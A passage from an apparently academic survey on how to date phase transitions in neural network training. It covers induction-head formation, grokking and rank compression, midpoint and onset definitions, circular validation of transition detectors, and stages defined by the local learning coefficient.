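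Dong found a related case in a small Pythia model. Dong continued training it on plain text for different lengths of time before adding passages of repeated tokens, which encourage induction. With no delay, induction formed about 506 steps after Dong added the passages. With a 600-step delay, it took 1,108 steps. With a 3,600-step delay, it did not form in the next 4,400 steps, although the previous-token head had kept growing throughout the delay. This failure depended on the data, since induction appeared in four of five attempts when repeated passages made up at least 71 percent of the mix.

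Suppose two training runs are identical up to step 3,000, when both have a previous-token head. The first continues on text with many repetitions and acquires induction at step 4,000. The second continues on text without repetitions and never acquires it. If the head is the beginning of induction, then induction also began in the second run. Saying that it began only in the first would make whether it had begun by step 3,000 depend on data that neither network had seen.

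A defender of the early date can accept that a transition may begin and then fail, just as a builder may lay a foundation and then abandon the house. But the builder lays the foundation to support a house, while the previous-token head can form because it helps with something other than induction. In that case, it would have formed even if induction had been impossible.

### The first step specific to the capability

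A better version of the argument excludes the first part of the mechanism and dates the onset to the first step specific to the capability. For induction, this is when a later head begins to use the previous-token head's information in its search. The previous-token head is then a precursor, necessary for the usual mechanism but not part of the transition.

This change removes much of the apparent disagreement in the public checkpoints. In Pythia at 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score was 0.37, but the highest prefix-matching score was only 0.019. By the next checkpoint, prefix matching had reached 0.93 and copying had also jumped. By this standard, induction began in the same interval as the behavior, and the checkpoints are too far apart to separate the two. Denser measurements in Howe's language with informative preceding tokens still show a gap. In runs where induction was possible,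 the early rise of the induction score came a median of 550 steps before copying met the criterion.

The modular addition network trains on a single task, so its key frequencies serve no other capability, and the rise in excluded loss shows that the network has started to use them for its answers. Epoch 1,400 is therefore a reasonable date for a step specific to modular addition, which still leaves a gap of 8,000 epochs before test loss drops. In BERT, the first onset is probably too early to date a step specific to grammatical judgment. Training loss and performance on other language tasks improved abruptly when syntactic attention formed, before BLiMP accuracy turned upward, so the attention pattern seems to serve more than grammatical judgment.

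This standard is hard to apply because a component that looks specific may turn out to have another use. For example, Olsson and colleagues described a translation head, which shows that a head with a high prefix-matching score may do something other than copy text. Specificity also depends on the training data, because the same head can have one use in a simple artificial language and several in ordinary text.

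Dating the transition from the first sign of induction is nevertheless the fairer standard for a detector based on the previous-token head. The detector's alarm then counts as a forecast, and its lead time is the interval between the alarm and the first sign of induction. If the head forms but induction never follows, the alarm counts as false, whereas dating the transition from the head's formation would make it a correct detection.

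## Disagreement about the midpoint and the end of a transition

Dating a transition by its midpoint avoids the argument over which early change counts as the start. But two signals from the same run can reach their midpoints at different steps, even when one is an exact function of the other. The end is even harder to date, because it depends on a final level that the signal may take a long time to reach or may not hold.

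### When two midpoints agree

If one signal is a straight-line function of another, both reach the midpoint of their change at the same step. If the function is nearly straight, the midpoints are nearly the same. For example, if the weight norm falls from 110 to 100 along a logistic curve with a time constant of 500 steps, the squared norm reaches its midpoint only 24 steps before the norm does. If the norm falls from 110 to 10 instead, the gap is 379 steps, because squaring is far from a straight line over that wider range. The same effect separated the two midpoints in the linear network.

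Accuracy usually changes much more steeply with whatever produces it, as in the earlier example with margins. Suppose the strength of a circuit rises from 0 to 1 along a logistic curve with a midpoint at step 10,000 and a time constant of 500. The network gets each test question right once the circuit's strength passes that question's minimum, so accuracy is the share of questions whose minimum has been passed. The minimums are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05.

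| Signal | Onset | Midpoint | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit strength | 8,901 | 10,000 | 11,099 |
| Accuracy, average minimum of 0.2 | 9,075 | 9,307 | 9,488 |
| Accuracy, average minimum of 0.5 | 9,871 | 10,000 | 10,129 |
| Accuracy, average minimum of 0.8 | 10,512 | 10,693 | 10,925 |

All three accuracy curves are several times as steep as the strength curve, but one of them has the same midpoint, so steepness alone doesn't make the midpoints differ. They differ when accuracy rises steeply at a strength above or below the halfway level. If strength follows a logistic curve with time constant k and the test questions require an average minimum strength of c, the gap is k ln(c/(1 − c)). The gap is therefore larger when the circuit grows more slowly. With c = 0.8 and k = 2,000, accuracy reaches its midpoint 2,773 steps after the circuit does. An easier set of test questions would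 give an earlier accuracy midpoint for the same network.

A midpoint resists noise better than an onset. The logistic curve is steepest at its midpoint, so a given error in the signal shifts the estimated step less. With k = 500, an error of 0.02 in the rescaled signal moves the midpoint by about 40 steps and the onset by about 111. But a wrong final level moves the midpoint more than the onset, and it moves completion much more than either. If a researcher sets the final level 10 percent too high, the onset moves 53 steps later, the midpoint 100 and completion 1,199.

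The midpoint can also fall at a step where nothing changes qualitatively. In the last row of the table, the circuit is at half strength at step 10,000, but accuracy is practically zero. The circuit works the same way as it did a hundred steps earlier and is only slightly stronger. This midpoint is convenient for comparing runs, but it doesn't mark when the ability or the mechanism appears.

### Rank that keeps falling after accuracy has risen

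*At-Grok Is Not Converged*, a 2026 preprint by a single author, Truong Xuan Khanh, examines a signal that keeps changing long after test accuracy has risen. The signal is the effective rank of the embedding matrix, defined as

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ².

The σᵢ are the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors along each of its independent directions. A matrix with four equal singular values has an effective rank of 4. If the values are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the effective rank is about 1.2, because one direction dominates.

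Khanh marks two training steps. T_grok is the first step at which the median test accuracy over seeds reaches 90 percent. T_compress is the first step after T_grok at which the median effective rank has completed 90 percent of its drop from its value at T_grok to its final level. The lag is the number of steps between them.

The main experiments trained small feedforward networks, which have no attention heads, on addition and multiplication modulo 59. Khanh ran six seeds per setting for 200,000 steps and held the overall weight norm fixed in each run. In the addition settings that grokked fastest, the effective rank was about 50 at T_grok and about 7 at the end. Across the settings where the rank fell, it was 3 to 5 times as high at T_grok as at the end. The median lag between T_grok and T_compress was 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks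 had taken to grok. The lag depends on the 90 percent level used to define T_compress. It is 0.65 times T_grok at an 80 percent level and 1.46 times T_grok at 95 percent, so Khanh claims only that it is at least 10,000 steps.

Two settings can have almost the same effective rank at T_grok and very different ranks at the end. On addition, the effective rank at T_grok was 46 with the smallest norm and 48 with the next norm up. By the end, it had fallen only to 42 with the smallest norm, where accuracy leveled off near 99 percent, but to 12 with the next norm up.

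In one-layer transformers the excess was smaller. The median effective rank at T_grok was about 1.3 times the final value for the embedding and 1.5 times for the output matrix. The median lag was about 27,000 steps, but these runs were erratic, and only 16 of the 21 fixed-norm runs reached 90 percent accuracy.

Khanh also trained a transformer with and without layer normalization (LayerNorm) and changed nothing else. By T_grok, the embedding had undergone 87 percent of its total fall in rank without LayerNorm and 25 percent with it. If the rank fell steadily, LayerNorm moved the midpoint of the fall from before the rise in accuracy to after it. The comparison used few seeds and at most 60,000 steps, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact percentages. The cause is unknown. Khanh suspected that LayerNorm delays compression by making the network insensitive to the scale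 of its inputs, and set out a test in advance. A simpler normalization with the same property did not delay compression, and 90 percent of the compression still came before T_grok.

These percentages are more informative than the lag. T_compress can only come after T_grok, so any further fall in rank produces a positive lag, even if the rank had nearly finished falling by T_grok. T_compress also marks a different stage in each network, because it is the point where 90 percent of the fall remaining after T_grok is complete. If 87 percent of the total fall comes before T_grok, 98.7 percent is complete at T_compress, compared with 92.5 percent if only 25 percent comes before T_grok. A long lag in the transformer without LayerNorm therefore reflects a slow final stage of compression, after most of the fall had already happened.

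### Does compression coincide with generalization?

Khanh presents the lag as a correction to an earlier result. In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) reported that the sudden drop in validation loss, the loss on withheld data, "coincides precisely with the onset of low-rank behavior." They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, largely following Nanda and colleagues, and plotted the effective rank of each weight matrix. The thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the claim and extends it to image classification.

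Both results can be right about the same run, because Yunis and colleagues compare the drop in loss with the start of low-rank behavior, while Khanh dates its end. The architecture probably matters too, because the transformer that Nanda and colleagues designed has no LayerNorm. Khanh found that most of the compression in such a network is over by the time accuracy rises, and the remaining fall would be easy to miss on a plot.

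The earlier claim also has limited precision because Yunis and colleagues judged the coincidence from curves averaged over three seeds. They note that the epoch of generalization varied more between seeds than their other measurements did. Averaging runs that grok at different times blurs both curves and can hide a short lag.

Their formula for effective rank also differs. It uses the singular values without squaring them and omits the exponential, so their signal is closer to the logarithm of Khanh's. Taking the logarithm is enough to move the midpoint. If the effective rank falls from 50 to 7, it is halfway down at 28.5, but its logarithm is halfway down when the rank is 18.7. On a logistic curve with k = 500, the logarithm reaches its midpoint 492 steps later. Squaring probably matters less for this dispute, since Khanh found an excess at T_grok in transformers with or without it. The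 earlier claim is wrong in saying that the low-rank solution is complete when the loss drops.

Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, measured the shape of the embedding instead of its rank. A network that adds by rotation should place the numbers around circles, so its embedding should contain loops. To find them, Tang and colleagues connected all points closer together than some distance and gradually increased that distance. A loop's persistence is the difference between the distance at which it appears and the larger distance at which it fills in. In a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 197, the highest loop persistence rose from about 0.08 to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the network generalized.

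To compare timing, they took the changes in accuracy and in the topological measures between checkpoints and found the time shift that best aligned the two series. In transformers, the topological change came about 1,000 steps after the change in accuracy, a lag of only two checkpoints, since checkpoints were 500 steps apart. In feedforward networks, the two changes came at about the same time. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also tracks the most persistent loop on a modular task and describes its rise as coinciding with grokking.

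| Source | Network | Signal | How the lag is defined | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yunis and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Effective rank, all weight matrices | Start of low rank against drop in loss, from plots | About zero |
| Tang and colleagues | Two-layer transformer with LayerNorm | Topology of internal representations | Best alignment of changes | About 1,000 steps |
| Tang and colleagues | Feedforward | Topology of internal representations | Best alignment of changes | About zero |
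| Khanh | Feedforward | Effective rank, embedding | T_compress − T_grok | 17,000 to 18,000 steps |
| Khanh | One-layer transformer without LayerNorm | Effective rank, embedding | T_compress − T_grok | About 27,000 steps |

The definition of the lag could explain much of the difference between 1,000 and 17,000 steps. Suppose accuracy jumps at step 10,000, and the effective rank completes half of its remaining fall in a burst at step 11,000 and the other half exponentially, with a time constant of 8,000 steps. The best alignment of the changes gives a lag of 1,000 steps, because the burst is the sharpest change in the rank. Measuring to T_compress, at about step 23,900, gives a lag of about 13,900 steps for the same curve.

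The signals may also track different changes, since a loop can stand out as soon as a few frequencies dominate the embedding, while weight decay is still shrinking the weaker directions that contribute to effective rank. Tang and colleagues also used moduli of 113, 149 and 197 and let the weight norm change freely, whereas Khanh used 59 and held the norm fixed in the main experiments. In both studies, the internal change came later in the transformer with LayerNorm than in the feedforward network. But Tang and colleagues changed the whole architecture at once, so their result can't confirm that LayerNorm caused the delay.

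Not all measures of compression lag. Tang and colleagues estimated that the local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the network's activations vary around a typical point, dropped from 20–25 to about 5 as the network grokked. Measuring rank, topology and intrinsic dimension in the same runs would show whether they change at different times. Khanh did not do this and calls the idea that rank and topology mark distinct events a hypothesis.

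The late fall in rank also occurs outside modular arithmetic. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* tracked the largest singular values of an attention matrix during training on the Dyck task. The gap between the top two was about 0.03 at the start, still small at grokking, and as large as 1.89 by the end of training. Without weight decay, it never exceeded 0.14. These results fit the view that weight decay keeps simplifying the network after it has generalized, much as it drives the cleanup phase in Nanda and colleagues' network.

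### End points that do not last

Dating a transition using a measure's final value assumes that the measure has stopped changing, which was not true in some feedforward networks that Khanh studied. With the weakest weight decay, the effective rank was about 22 when the network grokked and then held steady for a long time. Later the weight norm roughly doubled and the rank collapsed again, to about 4.

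Suppose the rank in such a run started at 50. If training stops during the plateau at rank 22, the midpoint of the fall is at 36 and completion is at 24.8. If training continues through the second collapse, the midpoint is at 27 and completion is at 8.6. The midpoint moves a little, but completion jumps from before the plateau to after it. Khanh checks that the rank has leveled off before using it as the final value. That check rules out a signal that is still falling, but a run that stopped during the plateau would pass it.

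Test accuracy can fall after rising, too. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) reports that when training continued for up to 10 million steps, test accuracy eventually fell a long way while training accuracy stayed perfect, a pattern it calls anti-grokking. The drop was notable in a feedforward network without weight decay and also occurred in a modular addition network. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) reports that in a control run with weight decay, accuracy dipped slightly from its peak and then leveled off.

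A late collapse in accuracy moves the midpoint and completion dates earlier. Suppose accuracy rises from 0 to 100 percent along a logistic curve with its midpoint at step 10,000 and k = 500, then falls to 40 percent much later. With 40 percent as the final level, the midpoint is the step at which accuracy first reaches 20 percent, which is step 9,307. Completion comes at 36 percent accuracy, at step 9,712, when the network is still getting most questions wrong. If accuracy fell all the way back to its starting level, rescaling the signal would mean dividing by zero, and neither date would be defined.

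In language models, a mechanistic signal can rise and then fall. In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, Howe found that the highest induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens of training. With a starting score of 0.02, the midpoint is 0.48 if the final score is taken to be 0.93, and 0.19 if it is taken to be 0.36. The score passed both levels between the same two public checkpoints, so the choice doesn't change the date in practice, though closer checkpoints would reveal a difference. The score measures only attention, so its fall doesn't establish that the model copied text less well.

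If a researcher uses the first stable plateau as the final level, a later reversal doesn't change the date of the original transition and can be dated separately. The researcher still has to decide how long a plateau must last, and should do so before looking at the runs.

### One event, several events or a gradual process

One of three possible interpretations of these disagreements is that each run contains a single event, which the signals reflect imperfectly. The best argument for it is the table of circuit strengths and accuracies, where one growing circuit produces three different midpoints for accuracy. Nothing else happens in that network, so the midpoints differ because of the choice of test questions, not because there are three events. Tang and colleagues provide some experimental support. When they scrambled at least 20 percent of the transformer's training labels, the network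 did not generalize, and the correlation between topology and accuracy largely disappeared.

Plotting one signal against the other at every checkpoint, for runs with different seeds, learning rates and weight decays, directly tests the single-event view. If all the points fall on one curve, the first signal determines the second, and a separate date for the second adds no information. The runs must vary because any two rising signals from a single run will form a curve. In Khanh's results on modular addition, accuracy and effective rank fail this test. When accuracy reached 90 percent, the rank was about 50 in the fastest settings and about 10 in the slowest.

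That failure favors the view that generalization and compression are separate events and should be dated separately. The strongest evidence for this view is that one can happen without the other. Hampton and colleagues trained modified transformers that grokked quickly, yet the embedding still had an effective dimensionality of about 80 at epoch 50,000. In ordinary transformers it had fallen to about 23, but grokking was unreliable. The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't identify a cause, but it shows that a network can generalize without this kind of compression.

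Defenders of the single-event view can reply that by this standard every new measurement might add an event. A reasonable limit is to count two events as separate only if an intervention can move or prevent one without doing the same to the other. LayerNorm partly meets this test, because it changes how much of the compression precedes generalization. A cleaner experiment would block further compression just after accuracy has risen. If accuracy stayed high for the rest of training, compression would be a later event that isn't necessary for generalization. In modular arithmetic, the evidence already favors separate dates for generalization and the end of rank compression. The evidence for dating the topological change separately is much weaker, since that change lags by two checkpoints in one architecture and not at all in another.

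The remaining view is that training is gradual and no date in it is special. In the exactly solvable linear network, the pattern grows from the first step, and its apparent start depends on the threshold. Training often looks gradual in larger networks too. Yunis and colleagues found that effective rank generally decreased throughout training in networks for images, speech and text, with no sudden move from memorization to generalization. In image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, Tang and colleagues saw persistence rise slowly, with no sharp change. One can still compute a midpoint for a signal that never changes quickly, but it marks only where half of the change has happened.

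Smooth curves are not enough to establish the gradual view, since a gradual signal can cross a point after which the outcome can no longer change. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, freezing the weight norm or removing weight decay right after memorization prevented grokking in all six runs, while all three untreated runs grokked. Repeating the intervention at a series of later steps, and recording what share of runs still generalize, would reveal such a point. A sudden rise in that share would be a reason to single out the step where it occurred, even if every measured signal were smooth. If the share rose slowly over most of training, the gradual view would be the best description, and a single date for the transition would be too precise.

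## When the reference date comes from the detector's own signal

Researchers can only find disagreements like these if they date each signal separately. If they take the reference date from the signal that the detector reads, the two dates will tend to agree whether or not either is right. The objection to this practice, circular validation, runs as follows:

1. Researchers call a detector accurate because its dates agree with the reference dates.
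2. They computed the reference dates from a signal S.
3. The detector also reads S.
4. Two rules that read the same signal will agree to some extent even if that signal has nothing to do with the transition.

When the reference date comes from the detector's own signal, some of the agreement between the date and the detector's output is not evidence of accuracy. Suppose the reference date is the midpoint of a fall in the weight norm, and the detector finds the steepest point of the same fall. On a logistic curve, the midpoint and the steepest point are the same step, so the timing error is zero. It would also be zero if someone had made the norm fall by raising the weight decay and the network had learned nothing.

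The problem is error that the two signals share, because it moves both dates in the same direction. Not all agreement between related signals is suspect. Every signal in a run comes from the same weights, and two good signals should agree because both respond to the same change in the network. The argument also doesn't show that the detector is wrong.

A forecast can fail even when it shares a signal with the reference. For example, if a rule uses the weight norm at step 5,000 to predict when the norm will reach its midpoint, the norm may take longer than predicted. But a correct forecast would show only that the norm is predictable, not that its midpoint is a good date for the transition.

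### Four forms of circularity

In the plainest case, the same signal is used both to date the transition and to detect it. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, trained small feedforward networks on addition modulo 97. They measured synergy, the information that neurons carry only in combination, and redundancy, the information that neurons share. They then divided training into phases with names such as "emergence" and "decoupling", largely by how the two measures rose and fell. In the emergence phase, synergy grows at the expense of redundancy. That growth can't confirm that synergy detects emergence, because Clauw and colleagues used it to identify the phase. Their claim that an early synergy peak predicts grokking is not circular in this way, since test accuracy determines whether a network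 grokked. But they tested it in only a few settings, and they say it needs more models and statistical tests.

A detector and a reference can also share inputs while measuring different things. Golwala's ILDR alarm depends on how the network represents held-out examples, and the reference date depends on whether it answers them correctly. If the held-out set were unusually easy, both dates would probably come early. This shared error is small when the held-out set is large, but it can be serious when both signals depend on the same noisy estimate.

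A measure designed in hindsight is circular because it is based on the end of the run. Researchers work out what the finished network does, measure how much of this is present at earlier checkpoints, and use that measure to date the transition. The measure is bound to fit the last checkpoint well, because they designed it to describe that checkpoint.

The last form of circularity is selection, in which researchers try many detectors, or many thresholds for one detector, and report those that match the reference. Suppose 20 independent signals have no relation to grokking, and a researcher correlates each with the grokking date over ten runs. The chance that at least one correlation is beyond ±0.63, the usual cutoff for statistical significance with ten runs, is about 64 percent. Golechha introduced three measures in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks* and found that they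 correlated more strongly with grokking than weight norms did. Such a comparison is circular if the researcher chose the measures by searching for good matches rather than fixing them in advance.

### What shared errors do to a ranking

Suppose the detector and the reference each miss the true date by a random amount. Let σ_D and σ_R be the standard deviations of their errors, and ρ the correlation between the errors. The standard deviation of the difference between the two dates, which serves here as their typical disagreement, is

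√(σ_D² + σ_R² − 2ρσ_Dσ_R).

The table uses a reference with an error of 500 steps.

| Detector | True error | Correlation with the reference's error | Disagreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the reference's signal | 500 | 0.9 | 224 |
| Shares some of its inputs | 500 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Independent | 300 | 0 | 583 |
| Independent and always right | 0 | 0 | 500 |

The independent detector has a true error of 300 steps and the circular detector, which uses the reference's signal, has a true error of 500, yet the independent detector ranks lower. Even a detector that is always right disagrees with the reference more than twice as much as the circular one does. With these true errors, the ranking would still be wrong at a weaker correlation, as long as it was above 0.32.

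If the errors are normally distributed, the independent detector is closer than the circular one to the true date in 66 percent of runs, but closer to the reference date in only 23 percent. Collecting more runs would therefore make researchers more confident in the wrong ranking.

A bias that both dates share is even harder to notice. If the reference and the circular detector are both 2,000 steps late on average, they still typically disagree by 224 steps, because the bias cancels when one date is subtracted from the other. An independent detector without the bias would seem to fire 2,000 steps early. Researchers might count this as an error or report it as a 2,000-step lead time, depending on what they hoped to find.

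### Progress measures built from the finished network

A progress measure is a signal that changes gradually before an abrupt change in behavior and is meant to be causally linked to it. The best-known examples are restricted loss and excluded loss, which Nanda and colleagues used to divide a modular addition network's training into phases. Restricted loss is the network's loss with only its key frequencies kept, and excluded loss is its loss with those frequencies removed. If someone then tested excluded loss as a detector of circuit formation, it would perfectly match the phase boundary at epoch 1,400, because that boundary is where excluded loss starts to rise. It would match even if excluded loss had risen for a reason unrelated to the circuit.

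The phases may still describe training well. Nanda and colleagues also found that training and test loss stayed flat during circuit formation, which the definition of the phase didn't guarantee. But changes in restricted and excluded loss at the phase boundaries can't show that these losses work as detectors, because they were used to set the boundaries.

Both measures also depend on hindsight, because the key frequencies come from the end of training. Hindsight can make even a network that learns nothing appear to progress steadily toward its final state. Suppose a network's weights take independent random steps from zero, and a researcher measures their cosine similarity to the final weights (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). With many weights, the similarity at step t of a run of T steps is close to √(t/T), so it reaches 0.5 a quarter of the way through the run and 0.9 after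 81 percent of it. The final weights are just where the run stopped, and stopping at a different step changes the earlier similarities. At step 25,000, the similarity is 0.5 if the run lasts 100,000 steps and 0.71 if it lasts 50,000.

Restricted loss is much less vulnerable because it measures how well the network performs with the key frequencies, and random weights would perform poorly. It can still miss a solution that the network later replaces. For example, a network might add by rotation at epoch 5,000 using frequencies 3, 20 and 50, then replace them with the five that remain at the end of training. Restricted loss would be high at epoch 5,000 even though the network already had a working circuit. The resulting date would mark when the final circuit formed, which could be thousands of epochs after the first working one.

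Clauw and colleagues add that relying on people to identify circuits can introduce subjective bias. This bias matters most for the boundaries, because a researcher who has already seen where test loss drops may look for a bend in the other curves near the same epoch.

Defenders of these measures can reply by citing ablations of the finished network, whose results don't depend on where any curve bends. These results are good evidence for the circuit, in which the network adds by rotation at its key frequencies.

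Ablations of the finished network are not evidence for the boundary dates, because their results would be the same if someone moved the start of circuit formation from epoch 1,400 to epoch 3,000. Repeating the ablation at each checkpoint doesn't settle the date either. Excluded loss is already such an ablation, and it produces a curve on which someone still has to decide which point marks the start of circuit formation.

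### Stages defined by the local learning coefficient

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a signal that doesn't require anyone to know the mechanism. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as one demands a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the local minimum. For small ε, and apart from a logarithmic factor,

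V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

where λ is the LLC. If the loss near the minimum is w₁² + w₂², then λ is 1, and reducing ε to a hundredth of its value reduces the volume to a hundredth. If the loss is w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, then λ is 0.5, and the same reduction leaves a tenth of the volume. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A low LLC therefore means that the network can tolerate many changes to its weights, and researchers also use it as a measure of the network's complexity.

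Researchers have to estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a real network by sampling. A sampling algorithm starts from a checkpoint and moves the weights at random, with one pull toward low loss and another toward the starting point. The estimate is proportional to the average loss of the sampled weights minus the loss at the checkpoint.

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at many checkpoints of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They smoothed the curve, computed its slope against the logarithm of training time, and placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero or nearly zero, which gave five stages. They then looked for changes in the model's behavior and structure within each stage.

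| Steps | Changes found |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predictions come close to bigram statistics (which token usually follows the current one) |
| 900 to 6,500 | The model starts to use token positions and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

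The scores for bigrams, attention and in-context learning don't use the LLC, so the match between these changes and the boundaries isn't circular. Two of the matches are quite specific, and neither was guaranteed. The model's predictions were closest to bigram statistics near step 900, and removing the positional information made almost no difference to the loss until the same boundary. The boundaries are also reproducible, since the first four stages appeared in all five training runs.

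The search for changes is a weaker test than it seems because the stages cover the whole run, so every change has to fall in one of them. Suppose a researcher tracks ten signals and each changes once, in one of the five stages at random. There is a 61 percent chance that each of the first four stages will contain at least one change. A short stage is a better test because a change is less likely to land in it by chance. The shortest stage after the first lasts from step 6,500 to step 8,500, but the scores of the previous-token heads rose during both this stage and the next one. The heads of the future induction circuit had also begun to work together before step 6,500.

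The procedure becomes circular when someone uses the boundaries to judge the LLC itself or its competitors. Hoogland and colleagues did this in an appendix with their second model, a small transformer that infers a linear rule from examples in its input. They used the LLC to place the model's stage boundaries at steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000. They then compared the LLC with statistics of the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss, and wrote that the Hessian "fails to detect three of the four stage boundaries".

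By this test, the Hessian could at best have tied with the LLC. Curvature began to fall around step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising. If curvature had defined the stages, step 20,000 would have been a boundary and the LLC would not have marked it. The comparison shows that the two signals behave differently, but not which one gives the right dates. The LLC separates some kinds of degeneracy that the Hessian can't distinguish, which is a reason to prefer it as a measure of degeneracy but doesn't make its plateaus the right places for boundaries.

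A strong enough theory could support the boundaries without any comparison. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which describes how Bayesian inference can move abruptly from one solution to a more accurate but more complex one as data accumulate. But ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, and nobody has worked out the general connection between the two. Also, the LLC rises in the transitions that Hoogland and colleagues use to illustrate the theory, but it fell in their language model between steps 6,500 and 8,500. They say that fully explaining such falls is an open problem.

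The boundaries also depend on practical choices, including checkpoint spacing, smoothing, the time axis and how small a slope counts as zero. The slope at a peak or trough of the LLC is zero on any time axis, but where the curve only flattens, the slope depends on the axis. A logarithmic axis magnifies slopes late in training, so with a fixed cutoff, a late flattening is less likely to count as a boundary.

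### Testing other signals against LLC stages

All of this would also apply to a later study that used these stages as reference dates. If another signal changed near steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000, that would show that the signal tracks the LLC, but it would show that the signal detects changes in the model's abilities only to the extent that the LLC detects them.

The agreement would be even weaker evidence if both measurements shared inputs. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies influence, an estimate of how giving one training example more weight would affect the loss on another. They predict that influence can peak during a transition, when the sampled network weights include both the old solution and the new one. Their estimate uses the same kind of random sampling around a checkpoint as the LLC. The LLC depends on the average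 of the sampled losses, and influence depends on their covariance, which measures how strongly the losses on two examples rise and fall together.

A sampling failure can affect both the LLC estimate and the measured influence between examples. Hoogland and colleagues warn that if the pull toward the checkpoint is too weak, the sampled weights can escape to a better solution. Suppose this happens in half of the samples, and the loss on every example is 0.4 nats lower in those samples. The average loss falls by 0.2 nats, which lowers the LLC estimate, and the covariance between the losses on any two examples rises by 0.04. The LLC estimate would dip and influence would peak at the same checkpoint, although nothing had happened in training.

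Lee and colleagues avoided this in their language models by comparing influence with induction scores and with earlier research on when the circuit forms. In a small model with checkpoints every 100 steps, the induction score began to rise just before influence among repeated tokens did. The score measures attention and influence measures losses, so the method did not guarantee this order. The order also suggests that influence detected the formation of induction heads in this run but gave no early warning of it.

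LLC studies can also take the reference date from a separate measurement. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that first learn a general method for a regression task and then specialize in the examples they were trained on. They dated the turning point to the step with the lowest loss on unfamiliar tasks, and estimated the LLC separately. An LLC curve with no change near that step would have counted against their explanation.

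### If a transition is whatever the statistic marks

These objections all depend on a transition having a date independent of the statistic that marks it. Operationalists reject that premise because they hold that a scientific concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. If a transition is just a plateau in the LLC or a jump in some other signal, the signal needs no outside reference.

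Several studies come close to this position. In the preprint *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) measured how strongly a language model preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones during training. They applied two standard methods for finding change points, where a series starts to behave differently, and interpreted each result as a qualitative transition in the model's ability. One method, CUSUM, picks the checkpoint where the averages before and after differ most. The other, from a software library called ruptures, splits the series into segments that are as uniform as possible.

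CUSUM and ruptures gave very different dates. On nine types of sentence, the model preferred the wrong sentences early in training and the right ones late. The average change point for these was step 20,367 with CUSUM and step 6,994 with ruptures, in a run of 30,800 steps. One likely reason is the version of CUSUM used, which compares the average preference before and after each possible split. If the preference grows by an equal amount at every checkpoint, the difference between the two averages is the same at every split, so noise decides the date. Noise has the most effect near the ends, where one of the averages covers only a few checkpoints. Consistent with this, many of the CUSUM dates are very early or very late. For one type of sentence, CUSUM gave step 30,000 and ruptures gave step 8,200.

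Manna and colleagues say they want to find "the moment when the critical separation occurs". If there is one such moment, the two methods can't both be right about it. A strict operationalist would say that both dates are correct because each method dates a different kind of transition.

*Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (Jithendrakumar, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, defines transitions by a threshold on class separability, a measure of how well a network's internal representations keep different kinds of images apart. Any change of more than 5 percent of its starting value between two measurements counts as a transition. Jithendrakumar measured class separability every 5 epochs over 50 epochs, so a run could have about ten transitions at most. The largest networks averaged 8.7 on one set of images, which means they crossed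 the threshold in almost every interval, and that is closer to steady training than to a series of transitions.

The count also depends on how often the researcher measures. A 10 percent rise over five epochs counts as one transition if the researcher measures only at the start and end, but as none if they measure every epoch and find five rises of 2 percent. Jithendrakumar chose separability over two other signals because it was the most sensitive to "reorganisation events", but the paper identifies those events by changes in separability, so the selection is circular.

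An operationalist can defend such a definition by showing that it is useful. On two image datasets, networks with more transitions had lower final test accuracy, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.87. But the larger networks had both more transitions and lower accuracy. Once Jithendrakumar controlled for the type of network, the correlations were 0.04 and −0.26, neither statistically significant. This was a fair test because final accuracy doesn't come from the separability signal, so the number of transitions could fail to predict it.

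Hu and colleagues kept the two definitions separate. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns every checkpoint to one of a few states, to 14 statistics of the network's weights, and chose the number of states using a criterion that penalizes extra ones. Because they defined phase transitions separately, as lasting changes in the way the loss curve bends, they were able to compare the transitions with the states.

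In modular addition, the memorization transition took place entirely within one state, so changes of state missed a transition under the loss-curve definition. If transitions had been defined as changes of state, there would have been no transition to miss. The opposite problem appears in image classification, where all 40 runs on one dataset passed through the same sequence of states although learning was smooth. An operationalist who defined transitions as changes of state would have to count every change of state in these smooth runs as a transition.

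If a transition is whatever the detector marks, as the operationalist holds, the detector can't be wrong. By definition, it has no false alarms, no misses and no timing error. Two detectors that disagree are measuring different things, so we can't ask which is better. To claim that a detector is accurate, we have to define transitions in a way that allows it to be wrong.

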